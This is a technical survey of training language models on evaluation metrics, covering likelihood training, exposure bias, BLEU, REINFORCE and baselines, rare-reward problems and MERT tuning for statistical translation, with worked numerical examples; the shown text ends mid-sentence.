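# Training language models directly on the evaluation metric, from BLEU to correct answers

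## Training on examples and training on a score

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to texts and writes new ones by sampling from those probabilities. Developers usually train it to imitate a large collection of existing texts by adjusting it until those texts become probable. They then judge it by a metric, which is a rule for scoring its outputs. The score may reflect overlap with a professional translation for a translation system, or the share of problems answered correctly for a mathematics model. Since the early 2000s researchers have also trained models on the metric itself. The model produces responses, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. The method started in statistical machine translation and moved to neural translation around 2015. By 2025 developers were using it to train reasoning models, which write out long derivations before they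 answer.

### Likelihood training

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, such as a question or a sentence to translate, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response y of T tokens is therefore a product:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

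Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards, call such a distribution over actions a policy.

Likelihood training, also known as cross-entropy training, takes a reference text for each prompt and minimises

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Every term varies smoothly with θ, so backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing how each parameter affects a differentiable quantity, can find exactly which way to move θ. At step t the model is always given the first t−1 tokens of the reference, regardless of what it would have written itself. This is called teacher forcing.

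In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) raise two objections to this procedure. One is that the training loss differs from the evaluation score. Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat", and after "the cat" a model gives "sat" a probability of 0.40 and "is" 0.60, while every other word has a probability of 1. The loss is −ln 0.40, or 0.92. Raising the probability of "sat" to 0.49 cuts the loss to 0.71, but a system that always outputs the most likely word still writes "the cat is on the mat", so any metric applied to its output stays the same. Raising the probability from 0.49 to 0.51 lowers the loss only to 0.67, but changes the output to "the cat sat on the mat".

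Task success can fall, not just lag, as a model's fit to its training data improves. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a graph-reasoning task and tracked how often at least one of N sampled responses was correct. This success rate sometimes fell even as the models' fit to the training distribution steadily improved. They explain that cross-entropy is an average over texts, so it can improve while the model gives some rare, good responses almost no probability. They also prove that likelihood training tends to give good responses enough probability for sampling to find them, which makes it useful preparation even though likelihood is a poor measure of success.

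### Exposure bias

The other objection is that the model is trained to predict each word only after a correct prefix, but in use it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. Ranzato and colleagues called this mismatch exposure bias and expected errors to accumulate as the text got longer.

In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) made the expectation precise by treating likelihood training as imitation of an expert from recorded actions. Let ε be the model's average error per token on reference prefixes. The total error over T tokens is Tε if mistakes do not cause further mistakes, and T²ε in the worst case. Perplexity, the usual summary of likelihood loss, depends only on ε, so it does not measure any accumulation. They had a small GPT-2 model continue 50-token Wikipedia prompts up to a length of 512 tokens, and used a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia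 as the expert. The accumulated error grew almost quadratically. It exceeded the no-accumulation level by 61% when the model always took the most likely token and by 39% when it sampled.

Not all the evidence suggests that exposure bias is serious. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave a model trained on Wikipedia either real prefixes or prefixes it had generated, and compared the quality of the text that followed. If exposure bias were serious, real prefixes should help a good deal, and more so as they get longer. But for prefixes of 20 to 60 words, the ratio of the two scores on BLEU, the translation metric defined below, stayed between 0.998 and 1.003. Even when the words in a prefix were shuffled, the model went back to writing passable text.

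Using a second model as the expert also poses a problem. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, trained a 4-billion-parameter student on the written reasoning of larger teacher models. As the text grew longer, the student's predictions on its own text drifted away from its predictions on the teacher's text, as exposure bias would suggest. But the teacher's predictions also drifted when it was given the student's text. Some of the growth that Arora and colleagues measured may therefore have occurred because the text was unfamiliar to the expert too.

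Tasks with exact answers show the effect more clearly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary from words to integers and asked them, turn after turn, to look up a word and add its value to a running sum. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. The more errors they planted in the record of earlier turns, the lower the accuracy at turn 100, even for models with over 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models in their "thinking" mode, trained with reinforcement learning, did not show this decline. That supports the case for training on rewards but doesn't prove it, because those models also work out each turn afresh, and deleting the earlier turns helped the other models too. The importance of exposure bias probably depends on the task, since an encyclopedia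 article can wander and still be acceptable, while a sum has to be exact.

An obvious fix is to feed the model some of its own words during training and keep the reference as the target. Ranzato and colleagues show the problem with this. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk", the next target is "walk" again, because the reference doesn't contain a continuation of the model's own text. A stronger teacher model can supply one, token by token. This is called on-policy distillation, and *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) applies it to heavily compressed models. Where no such teacher exists, training can use a score for the finished response instead.

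### Two scores: exact match and BLEU

In mathematics, the reward R is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) implements this in about twenty lines of code. The program finds the last boxed expression in the response, or the text after the word "answer" if there is no box, strips the surrounding spaces, and checks whether the string is identical to the key. The metric and the reward are the same here, because the accuracy a benchmark reports is the average of R over its problems.

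The derivation doesn't affect the grade. *What Broke & Why* (2026) bases its whole approach on checking only the result, because for many tasks the result is easy to check but the right way to reach it is hard to demonstrate. The grade is also very sparse. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning model, responses in training could run to 65,536 tokens, and a rule checked only the answer at the end, with a further reward for putting the reasoning inside the prescribed tags. String matching can also reject a correct answer, such as "0.5" when the key is "1/2".

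Translation has no answer key, because a sentence has many good translations. BLEU, which researchers at IBM published in 2002, measures closeness to one or more human reference translations by counting shared n-grams, runs of n consecutive words. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, give the definition. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the fraction of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. The count is clipped: an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. Without clipping, the output "the the the the the the" would have a perfect p₁ against "the cat sat on the mat". With clipping it gets 2/6. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four precisions times a brevity penalty BP:

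$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & c\ge r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & c<r\end{cases}$$

where c is the length of the output and r that of the reference (with several references, the one closest in length). The penalty is there because precision alone favours saying little. The fragment "the cat sat on" has four perfect precisions, and BP = e^(1−6/4) brings its score down to 0.61.

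Now take the output "the cat is on the mat" against the reference "the cat sat on the mat".

| n | n-grams in the output | also in the reference | pₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the, cat, is, on, the, mat | the, cat, on, the, mat | 5/6 |
| 2 | the cat, cat is, is on, on the, the mat | the cat, on the, the mat | 3/5 |
| 3 | the cat is, cat is on, is on the, on the mat | on the mat | 1/4 |
| 4 | the cat is on, cat is on the, is on the mat | none | 0/3 |

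The lengths are equal, so BP is 1. But one factor in the product is zero, so BLEU is 0 even though the sentence is nearly right. "The cat sat on the dog" also has a single wrong word, and a worse one, but its precisions of 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3 give a BLEU of 0.76. The scores differ because an error in the middle of a short sentence breaks every four-word run, while an error at the end breaks only one.

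None of this matters much for BLEU's original purpose. Papineni and colleagues add up the matches over all sentences of a test set before dividing, and they compute the brevity penalty over the whole set so that individual sentences have some freedom in length. Pooling the sentence above with one perfect six-word translation gives precisions of 11/12, 8/10, 5/8 and 3/6 and a BLEU of 0.69, while the two separate scores average 0.50. The evidence Papineni and colleagues give for BLEU also concerns whole systems. In a French–English comparison of six systems, one of them a human translator, BLEU had a correlation of 0.9958 with human ratings of fluency. That correlation supports ranking systems by their scores on 100 documents, but it gives little reason to trust the score of one sentence.

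A training procedure needs exactly that, one number for each sampled response. Filipek (2025), in *TensorBLEU*, a fast implementation of BLEU for use inside training, points out that a single score for a whole batch of outputs gives only a weak, averaged signal. It would reward bad sentences for the company they keep. The usual remedy is to compute BLEU sentence by sentence and smooth away the zeros, and Filipek's program offers three ways to do it. On the example above, a common version of each gives these results:

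- Replacing the zero count by 0.1 gives 0.25.
- Replacing it by one half gives 0.38.
- Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator of p₂, p₃ and p₄ gives 0.49.

Anyone who trains on "BLEU" has thus already chosen a stand-in for the metric that appears in the results table.

### The expected reward

With a reward for each response, the goal is to find parameters that make the average reward as high as possible:

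$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_{y}p_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$$

The outer average runs over prompts and the inner one over responses sampled from the model. This addresses both objections to likelihood training, since R can be the metric and the model trains on its own text. For a right-or-wrong reward, J is the average probability of a correct answer. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) notes that some implementations use +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the expected reward is then 2p−1, and the same policy is optimal.

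In the two-sentence example, let p be the probability of "sat". The reference has a BLEU of 1 and the alternative an unsmoothed BLEU of 0, so J = p, while likelihood training maximises log p. Both rise with p, and with a single prompt the choice hardly matters. Over many prompts it does. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out the difference for right-or-wrong rewards. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p multiplied by 1/p, so a problem that the model solves 1% of the time counts a hundredfold, and one that it solves half the time counts double. Under J every problem has weight 1. The expansion

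$$\log p=-(1-p)-\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2-\tfrac{1}{3}(1-p)^3-\cdots$$

shows the relation: apart from a constant, the expected reward is the first term. When success is already likely the later terms are negligible. On hard problems they dominate, and maximising J pays those problems comparatively little attention.

Ordinary backpropagation cannot maximise J because it needs every step from the parameters to the final number to be differentiable, and sampling a word is not. Once the model has drawn "is", the response is a fixed string, and R depends only on that string. A tiny change in the parameters nearly always leaves the string unchanged, so the derivative of its reward is zero. Where the change turns "is" into "sat", the reward jumps from 0 to 1 and has no derivative. RBC Borealis' *Tutorial #7* makes the same point about BLEU, which we can compute for a given sentence but have no smooth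 way to improve.

J has no such jumps. In the sum over responses, the rewards are constants and the probabilities vary smoothly, so J could be differentiated term by term if the sum were short enough to write out. The example had only two possible texts, but Ranzato and colleagues put the general number at W^T for a vocabulary of W words and a length of T. With 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, that is between 10⁴⁰ and 10¹²⁰ texts. At the 65,536 tokens that DeepSeek allowed, the same small vocabulary gives a number with more than 262,000 digits. Likelihood training doesn't require this sum, because each reference text contributes a single term. Maximising J requires sampling a few responses, grading them, and estimating the gradient from the grades, which is what a policy-gradient algorithm does.

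## Raising a score by sampling with the policy gradient, 1992–2001

Sampling can estimate any quantity that is an average over the model's own responses: draw some responses, compute the quantity for each, and take the mean. The gradient of J, which lists the derivative of the expected reward with respect to every parameter, does not have this form at first sight. For a single prompt x it is

$$\nabla J=\sum_{y}R(x,y)\,\nabla p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

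The factors ∇p are not probabilities. Probabilities always add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to 0, and some of them are negative. An identity from elementary calculus repairs this. The derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, hence ∇p = p ∇log p, and

$$\nabla J=\sum_{y}p_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

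The gradient of the expected reward is now an average over responses. We can estimate it by sampling a response, grading it, and multiplying the grade by the gradient of the response's log-probability, which backpropagation computes. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) does this with one sampled translation per source sentence. The estimate uses the value of the reward R but not its derivative, so the reward can come from BLEU, a program that checks an answer, or a person.

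Because the probability of a response is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum, and the estimate from one response becomes

$$R(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Likelihood training uses the same sum, with the reference in place of y and no factor R. A policy-gradient update is therefore a likelihood update on a text the model generated, scaled by that text's reward. A text with a reward of 0 produces no update, and one with a negative reward becomes less likely.

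Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, published the method for neural networks whose units produce random outputs and called it REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The factor is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, and the eligibility is the derivative of the log-probability. Williams proved that the average update equals the learning rate times the gradient of the expected reward if all parameters share one learning rate. A second theorem covers a network that acts for k steps and gets a single reward at the end, as a language model does when it writes a response. He treated the steps as k copies of the network with identical weights and added up their eligibilities, so each parameter needs only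 one running total, kept until the reward arrives.

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved a more general result, the policy gradient theorem. An agent in state s takes action a with probability π(a | s), and Q(s, a) is the reward it can expect afterwards. Then

$$\nabla J=\sum_{s}d(s)\sum_{a}\nabla\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)$$

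where d(s) measures how often the agent visits each state. Changing the parameters also changes which states the agent gets into, and one might expect a derivative of d in the formula, which would be hard to estimate. There is none. For a language model, s is the prompt with the tokens written so far, a is the next token, and Q is the average final reward of all the ways the model might finish the response from there.

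Text generation is an easy case for this theory. As RBC Borealis notes, the "environment" is only the model's own decoder, which can restart from the same prompt any number of times. A robot can't return to exactly the same situation. Later methods for mathematics use these restarts to compare several responses to one problem.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a model can give only three responses to a prompt, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Only B is correct, so the rewards are 0, 1 and 0, and the expected reward J is 0.3. The parameters are three logits, the raw scores z that the softmax function turns into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same simplification, with whole responses as the options and a reward of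 0 or 1.

For a softmax, the derivative of log p(y) with respect to logit k is 1 − p_k if y is response k and −p_k otherwise. Putting this into the formula for ∇J gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k}=p_k\,(R_k-J)$$

which is 0.6 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.18 for A, 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = +0.21 for B, and 0.1 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.03 for C. A response gains if it scores above the average, and the size of the change depends on how often the model already gives it.

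A real language model has to estimate these numbers from samples. If it samples B, the estimate for B's logit is 1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.7. If it samples A or C, the estimate is 0. The average is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, the correct value, but no single sample gives an estimate close to it.

### Baselines

Subtracting a number b from every reward reduces this scatter and leaves the average alone. The subtracted part contributes

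$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_{y}\nabla p_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla\sum_{y}p_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

The proof takes b outside the sum, so b must not depend on the sampled response. If it did, the result could be badly wrong. For example, setting b equal to R would make every update zero. The baseline may depend on the prompt, and in the version of Sutton and colleagues it may be any function of the state, so each token can have its own baseline computed from the tokens before it. The difference R − b is the advantage of the response.

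With b = 0.3, the average reward, the one-sample estimates for B's logit become these:

| Sampled response | Probability | Reward | Estimate with no baseline | Estimate with b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Mean | | | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Variance | | | 0.103 | 0.034 |

The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, falls to a third, so a third as many samples give the same precision. As the table shows, this is because the baseline lets the model learn from wrong responses, not only right ones. Training makes a wrong response less likely, which raises the probability of B.

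A baseline helps more when every response gets a positive reward. If we add 1 to all three rewards, making them 1, 2 and 1, the exact gradient stays the same. Without a baseline, though, the variance for B's logit rises to 0.607, because each sample now pushes up whichever response the model drew. With the new average reward of 1.3 as the baseline, the variance is 0.034 again. BLEU scores are never negative, so training on them has this problem. Kiegeland and Kreutzer used a running average of past rewards as the baseline. When they adapted a German–English system to a new domain, plain policy gradient raised BLEU from 20.4 to 22.6, and adding the baseline raised it to 24.5.

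The average reward is not quite the best choice for b. Sutton proposed it in 1984 without an analytical reason, according to Weaver and Tao's *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2001). For a choice between two outputs, Peter Dayan showed in 1990 that the variance is lowest when b weights each output's reward by the probability of the other output. This formula applies to B's logit because it matters only whether the sample is B, and it gives b = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. With that baseline, each of the three samples gives an estimate of exactly 0.21, so the variance is zero. But calculating this baseline requires knowing the rewards of all the responses beforehand, which would make sampling unnecessary.

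Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter, in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, give the general rule. The best constant baseline is an average of the rewards in which each response counts in proportion to its squared gradient, and any other baseline adds variance in proportion to its squared distance from the best one:

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla\log p_\theta\rVert^2R\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla\log p_\theta\rVert^2\big]},\qquad \text{extra variance}=(b-b^*)^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla\log p_\theta\rVert^2\big]$$

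Over all three logits of the example, b* is 0.48. The total variance is 0.181 with no baseline, 0.074 with the average reward and 0.057 with b*, so most of the reduction comes from having any sensible baseline. Williams had reached a similar view from simulations. An adaptive baseline greatly sped up learning, while Dayan's refinement seemed to add only a little and was harder to estimate. The formula also shows that a baseline can increase the variance, as any value above 0.96 would here.

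Weaver and Tao proved that in tasks where rewards keep coming, the best constant baseline approaches the average reward as the agent discounts later rewards less and less. They trained 100 controllers with this baseline and 100 without it to control a simulated gymnast, a two-link figure swinging from a high bar. All but a few of the controllers trained with the baseline matched the best one they had programmed by hand, compared with far fewer of those trained without it.

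Momentum, which averages gradients over successive updates, is another way to use noisy estimates. Wang and colleagues prove that more averaging, within limits, speeds up training when the gradients are exact. They also prove that noise from sampled responses can hide this gain. In a test on a 32-billion-parameter model, averaging over more updates than usual raised mean validation accuracy by nearly 2 percentage points.

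### One reward for every token

The token formula multiplies every term by the same number R. If a model writes "the cat is on the mat" and gets a low score because of "is", that low score also multiplies the terms for "the" and "mat". Williams described this as spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times, and he found the multi-step version of REINFORCE especially slow.

The shared reward does not bias the gradient. If the choice of some token has no effect on the final score, Q is the same for every word that could have stood there. Q then acts as a baseline for that position, so by the proof above the token's average contribution to the gradient is zero. Over many samples, the contributions from "the" cancel out, while those from "is" add up. But in any single update, the contributions from tokens that don't affect the score add noise, and a longer response has more of them.

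Williams suggested that when rewards arrive along the way, each action should be credited only with the rewards that come after it. This doesn't help when a response is graded only at the end, since every token comes before the grade. Sutton and colleagues instead proposed training a second function, V(s), to predict the expected reward from each state, and weighting each action by its advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better it is than expected. They considered such a function essential for fast learning, and wrote that REINFORCE had received relatively little attention because it was so slow without one. Predicting from a half-finished derivation whether the final answer will be right is hard, and later papers on mathematics differed on whether to attempt it.

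### When correct responses are rare

If B's probability p in the three-response example is instead 0.001, with A and C sharing the rest, the exact gradient on B's logit is p(1 − p) = 0.000999, about 210 times smaller than before. The standard deviation of a one-sample estimate shrinks far less, to 0.032, which is 32 times the gradient, compared with 1.5 times at p = 0.3. Using the average reward as a baseline reduces the variance only from 0.000997 to 0.000995, because that average is now almost zero. If someone supplied the correct response, likelihood training on it would have a gradient of 1 − p = 0.999 on the same logit.

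There are two problems here, and more sampling fixes only one of them. The first is that the model rarely samples B. Qiao, He and colleagues (2026) calculate the odds in *From Imitation to Reward Discovery*. If each sample succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N samples is 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the first success takes 1/p samples on average. At p = 0.001, that is 1,000 samples, and a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3,000. Methods that compare responses to the same prompt need both successes and failures in the group. A group of G responses contains both with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. For eight responses, this is 94% at p = 0.3 and 0.8% at p = 0.001.

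The other trouble is that the exact gradient is small too. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for any prompt

$$\lVert\nabla J\rVert\le C\cdot\big(\text{standard deviation of }R\big)^{2/3}$$

where C depends on the length of the response and on how strongly the logits react to the parameters. The average reward doesn't appear in the bound. If every response that the model is likely to give has a BLEU of about 0.2, the gradient is close to zero even though a perfect translation exists. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient of a whole batch, but that leaves the hard prompts as small a part of it as before.

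Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5, two language models from 2019. Three of the seven datasets had many prompts where the rewards were low and nearly identical, and policy-gradient training raised those rewards only slightly. Higher learning rates and more random sampling did not solve the problem, but a short phase of likelihood training did. On some datasets, reward training that followed likelihood training on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it achieved after likelihood training on all of them.

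In the extreme case, a model with random parameters and a vocabulary of 10,000 words has a 10⁻²⁴ chance of writing a given six-word sentence. RBC Borealis concludes, as do Kiegeland and Kreutzer, that policy-gradient training of a translation system from scratch would fail because the model would never see a useful reward. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove a version of this for a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns and each prompt has one correct response. If the starting model gives that response with probability α, the number of graded samples needed grows as 1/α. If the model does no better than chance, α falls exponentially with the length of the response, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially. They also prove that in the worst case no other algorithm that sees only the final reward can do substantially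 better. The barrier therefore comes from the feedback, and could be removed by grading every token as it appears, where such grades exist, but not by improving REINFORCE.

How the model gets its first successes also matters. Qiao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on simulated multi-step household tasks. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning alone, it completed 86.6% of unfamiliar tasks. With 40 steps in which a larger teacher corrected the model's own attempts, followed by 60 of reinforcement learning, it completed 96.7%. When the model instead spent the first 40 steps imitating the teacher's own attempts, it completed 80.3%, less than with reinforcement learning alone, perhaps because of exposure bias.

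### Samples from another policy

Rare successes take many samples to find, so it would help to reuse old responses or take them from a better model. The formula for ∇J does not allow this directly, because it averages over responses sampled from the current model, which are called on-policy. After a single update, the responses already collected come from a slightly different model and are, strictly speaking, off-policy.

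Suppose that another model q gives response B 60% of the time. Averaging R ∇log p over its responses gives 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for B's logit, twice the true value. The standard correction multiplies each sample by an importance weight, the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,R(x,y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\nabla J$$

Here the weight for B is 0.3/0.6, which restores 0.21. The correction is exact as long as q gives some probability to every rewarded response that the current model could write. But it is very noisy for long texts, because the weight is a product over tokens. If the current model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than q does, the weight is about 21,000. Practical algorithms clip the weights, which reduces the noise but makes the correction inexact.

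Exactness may matter less than it seems, since Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu got their best guarantee by dropping the weights. They assumed one correct response per prompt and a reward of 0 or 1, so any rewarded sample is the correct response, whichever model generated it, and making it more likely is always right. This argument no longer holds for graded scores like BLEU, which also give mediocre responses some credit.

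Human translations add little as off-policy samples, according to RBC Borealis. Each reference matches itself perfectly and has a BLEU of 1, so the rewards are all equal and training reduces to likelihood training. Computing the weights would also require estimating the probability that a human translator would have chosen each word.

### What convergence guarantees

Sutton and colleagues proved that, for a policy-gradient method with a learned value function, the gradient tends to zero if the step sizes shrink towards zero slowly enough and the rewards and the curvature of the policy are bounded. They describe this as convergence to a locally optimal policy, but the gradient can also tend to zero at a saddle point or on a plateau. The theorem assumes exact averages at each update, with no sampling noise.

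Williams discusses an algorithm that chooses between two actions and, without a baseline, shifts probability towards the chosen one in proportion to its reward. On average it always moves towards the better action, but noise can make it settle permanently on the worse one. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0.5, both actions start at probability 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.5. Each time the algorithm picks the worse action, the probability of the better one falls by a quarter, which makes it more likely to pick the worse action again. The chance that it never picks the better action is about 9%. A smaller learning rate makes this much less likely. A baseline between the two rewards removes the problem, because choosing the worse action then lowers its probability.

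Getting close to a stationary point can also take many samples. *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026) proves a lower bound for methods that, like REINFORCE, learn only from rewards and log-probability gradients under one policy at a time. In the worst case, these methods need on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples to reduce the gradient to size ε, so halving ε takes 16 times as many. Methods that can compare two policies on linked samples need on the order of 1/ε³.

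Even then, a small gradient is weak evidence of success. In the three-response example, the gradient on the correct logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.000999 whether the model is right once in a thousand tries or wrong once in a thousand, so only the average reward can distinguish the two cases.

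## Tuning statistical translation systems to BLEU, 2002–2012

Translation researchers trained systems to raise BLEU long before they used policy gradients to do it. In the 2000s, the last stage of building a statistical system involved setting so few parameters that a direct search could find good values. *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation* (Neubig and Watanabe, 2016) surveys twelve years of this work.

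The most common type, the phrase-based system, used a large table of phrase pairs in two languages, with probabilities counted from translated documents. To translate a sentence, the system cut it into phrases, looked up translations and tried them in different orders, dropping unpromising attempts along the way. This left a list of perhaps 100 or 200 complete candidates. For the French sentence "la délégation chinoise appuiera pleinement la présidence", the list might include "the chinese delegation will fully support the presidency" and "the delegation of china will support the chair in full". The system then scored each candidate e with a weighted sum and output the one with the highest score:

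$$\text{score}(e)=w\cdot h(e)=w_1h_1(e)+w_2h_2(e)+\dots+w_Mh_M(e)$$

The features h are measurements of the candidate, and the weights w determine how much each one counts. Smith and Eisner (2006), in *Minimum Risk Annealing for Training Log-Linear Models*, used eight features. Four were translation probabilities, for phrases and for single words in both directions. One was the probability of the English text under a language model, and the other three tracked the number of phrases, the number of words and the amount of reordering. Tuning meant choosing the eight weights. Developers chose them using a separate set of about a thousand sentences, because the phrase table contained long passages memorised from its training data, and tuning on that data would have made the system rely on those passages too much.

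### Minimum error rate training

In 2002 Franz Josef Och and Hermann Ney chose the weights that maximized the likelihood of the best candidates on each list. A year later, Och's *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (2003) introduced a method, usually called MERT, that chooses them using only the metric score of the top-ranked candidate on each list. That score stays constant as the weights change, then jumps when one candidate overtakes another, so it has no useful gradient. But MERT can locate the jumps exactly along any straight line through the space of weights.

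Let w be the current weights, v a direction in which to change them and s the size of the step. A candidate's score is then

$$(w+s\,v)\cdot h(e)=w\cdot h(e)+s\;v\cdot h(e)$$

which is a straight line in s. It starts from the candidate's current score, and its slope is v·h(e). Suppose the search changes only the weight on the number of words. The slope is then the length of the candidate, and a larger s favours longer translations. Here are three candidates for a sentence whose reference is "the cat sat on the mat":

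| Candidate | Score at step s | Wins when | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat on | −5 + 4s | s < 0.5 | 0.61 |
| the cat sat on the dog | −6 + 6s | 0.5 < s < 1.5 | 0.76 |
| the cat sat on the mat there now | −9 + 8s | s > 1.5 | 0.68 |

The first two lines cross where −5 + 4s = −6 + 6s, at s = 0.5, and the last two cross at s = 1.5. Three BLEU scores therefore cover every possible step, and any s between 0.5 and 1.5 is optimal. With longer lists, a program sorts the lines by slope and finds those that are highest at some value of s, which form the upper envelope.

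*Minimum Error Rate Training and the Convex Hull Semiring* (2013) explains that a candidate below the envelope can never have the highest score, so there is no need to compute its BLEU. This saves time, but a search over one weight can miss the best translation. If the list also contained the reference itself with a score of −7 + 6s, the reference would always score one point below "the cat sat on the dog". No change to the word-count weight could select it, so the search would have to adjust another feature's weight.

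With a thousand sentences, the program collects the crossing points of all of them. No output changes between one crossing and the next, so the program can add up the n-gram counts and lengths and compute the BLEU of the whole set exactly. The best step for the set may differ from the best step for a single sentence. Suppose a second sentence, also with a six-word reference, has only one candidate, with eight words and as many matches as the last row of the table. The pooled BLEU is 0.76 if the first output is "the cat sat on", 0.71 if it ends in "the dog" and 0.68 if it is the longest candidate. The best step is now below 0.5, because the second sentence's two extra words cancel the brevity penalty for the four-word output. MERT can exploit this because it optimises the corpus score itself.

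The full algorithm repeats this search:

1. Translate the tuning set with the current weights and add the new candidates to the lists.
2. Search along each feature in turn, make the change that improves BLEU most, and continue until no change helps.
3. Repeat step 2 from several random starting weights and keep the best result.
4. Return to step 1, and stop when no new candidates appear.

The random starts are necessary because changing one weight at a time often ends at a local optimum, where no single change helps but a combination might. Even with random starts, different runs can produce noticeably different systems.

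The search is exact only for the candidates on the lists. Neubig and Watanabe note that if these candidates are all much too short, the search may favour length so strongly that the next round of translations is far too long. Merging old and new lists reduces this problem. Chung and Galley (2012), in *Direct Error Rate Minimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, avoided the lists by running the translation system for every setting they tried. This let them tune settings that MERT cannot handle, such as how far a phrase may move, which raised BLEU by 0.27 to 0.35 points on three language pairs.

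MERT worked well with about 20 features. With many more, it became slow, and it overfitted the tuning set because it does nothing to limit extreme weights. For small feature sets, it was hard to replace. According to Neubig and Watanabe, 80% of systems entered in the 2011 Workshop on Machine Translation, an annual competition, used MERT, and 63% still did in 2014.

### From the winner's score to the expected score

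To get a gradient, researchers replaced the winner's score with an average over the list. Smith and Eisner turned the scores into probabilities and took the expected loss, which they called the risk. Written as a reward to be maximised, with R_k as the BLEU of candidate k, their objective for one sentence is

$$J=\sum_{k}p_k\,R_k,\qquad p_k=\frac{\exp\big(\gamma\,w\cdot h(e_k)\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(\gamma\,w\cdot h(e_j)\big)}$$

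The number γ controls how sharp the distribution is. At γ = 0 all candidates are equally likely. As γ grows, the probability of the candidate with the highest model score approaches 1, so J approaches the score that MERT optimises.

In the three-candidate example with γ = 1, the probabilities at s = 0 are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the expected BLEU is 0.648. A step to s = 0.1 doesn't change the winner, so the winner's BLEU stays at 0.607. But the step moves some probability from the first candidate to the second, which raises the expected BLEU to 0.655. The gradient of the expected BLEU therefore points in the right direction well before the winner changes at s = 0.5.

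This J is the expected reward that neural systems later maximised, except that the average covers a fixed list instead of every text the model could write. Its gradient is

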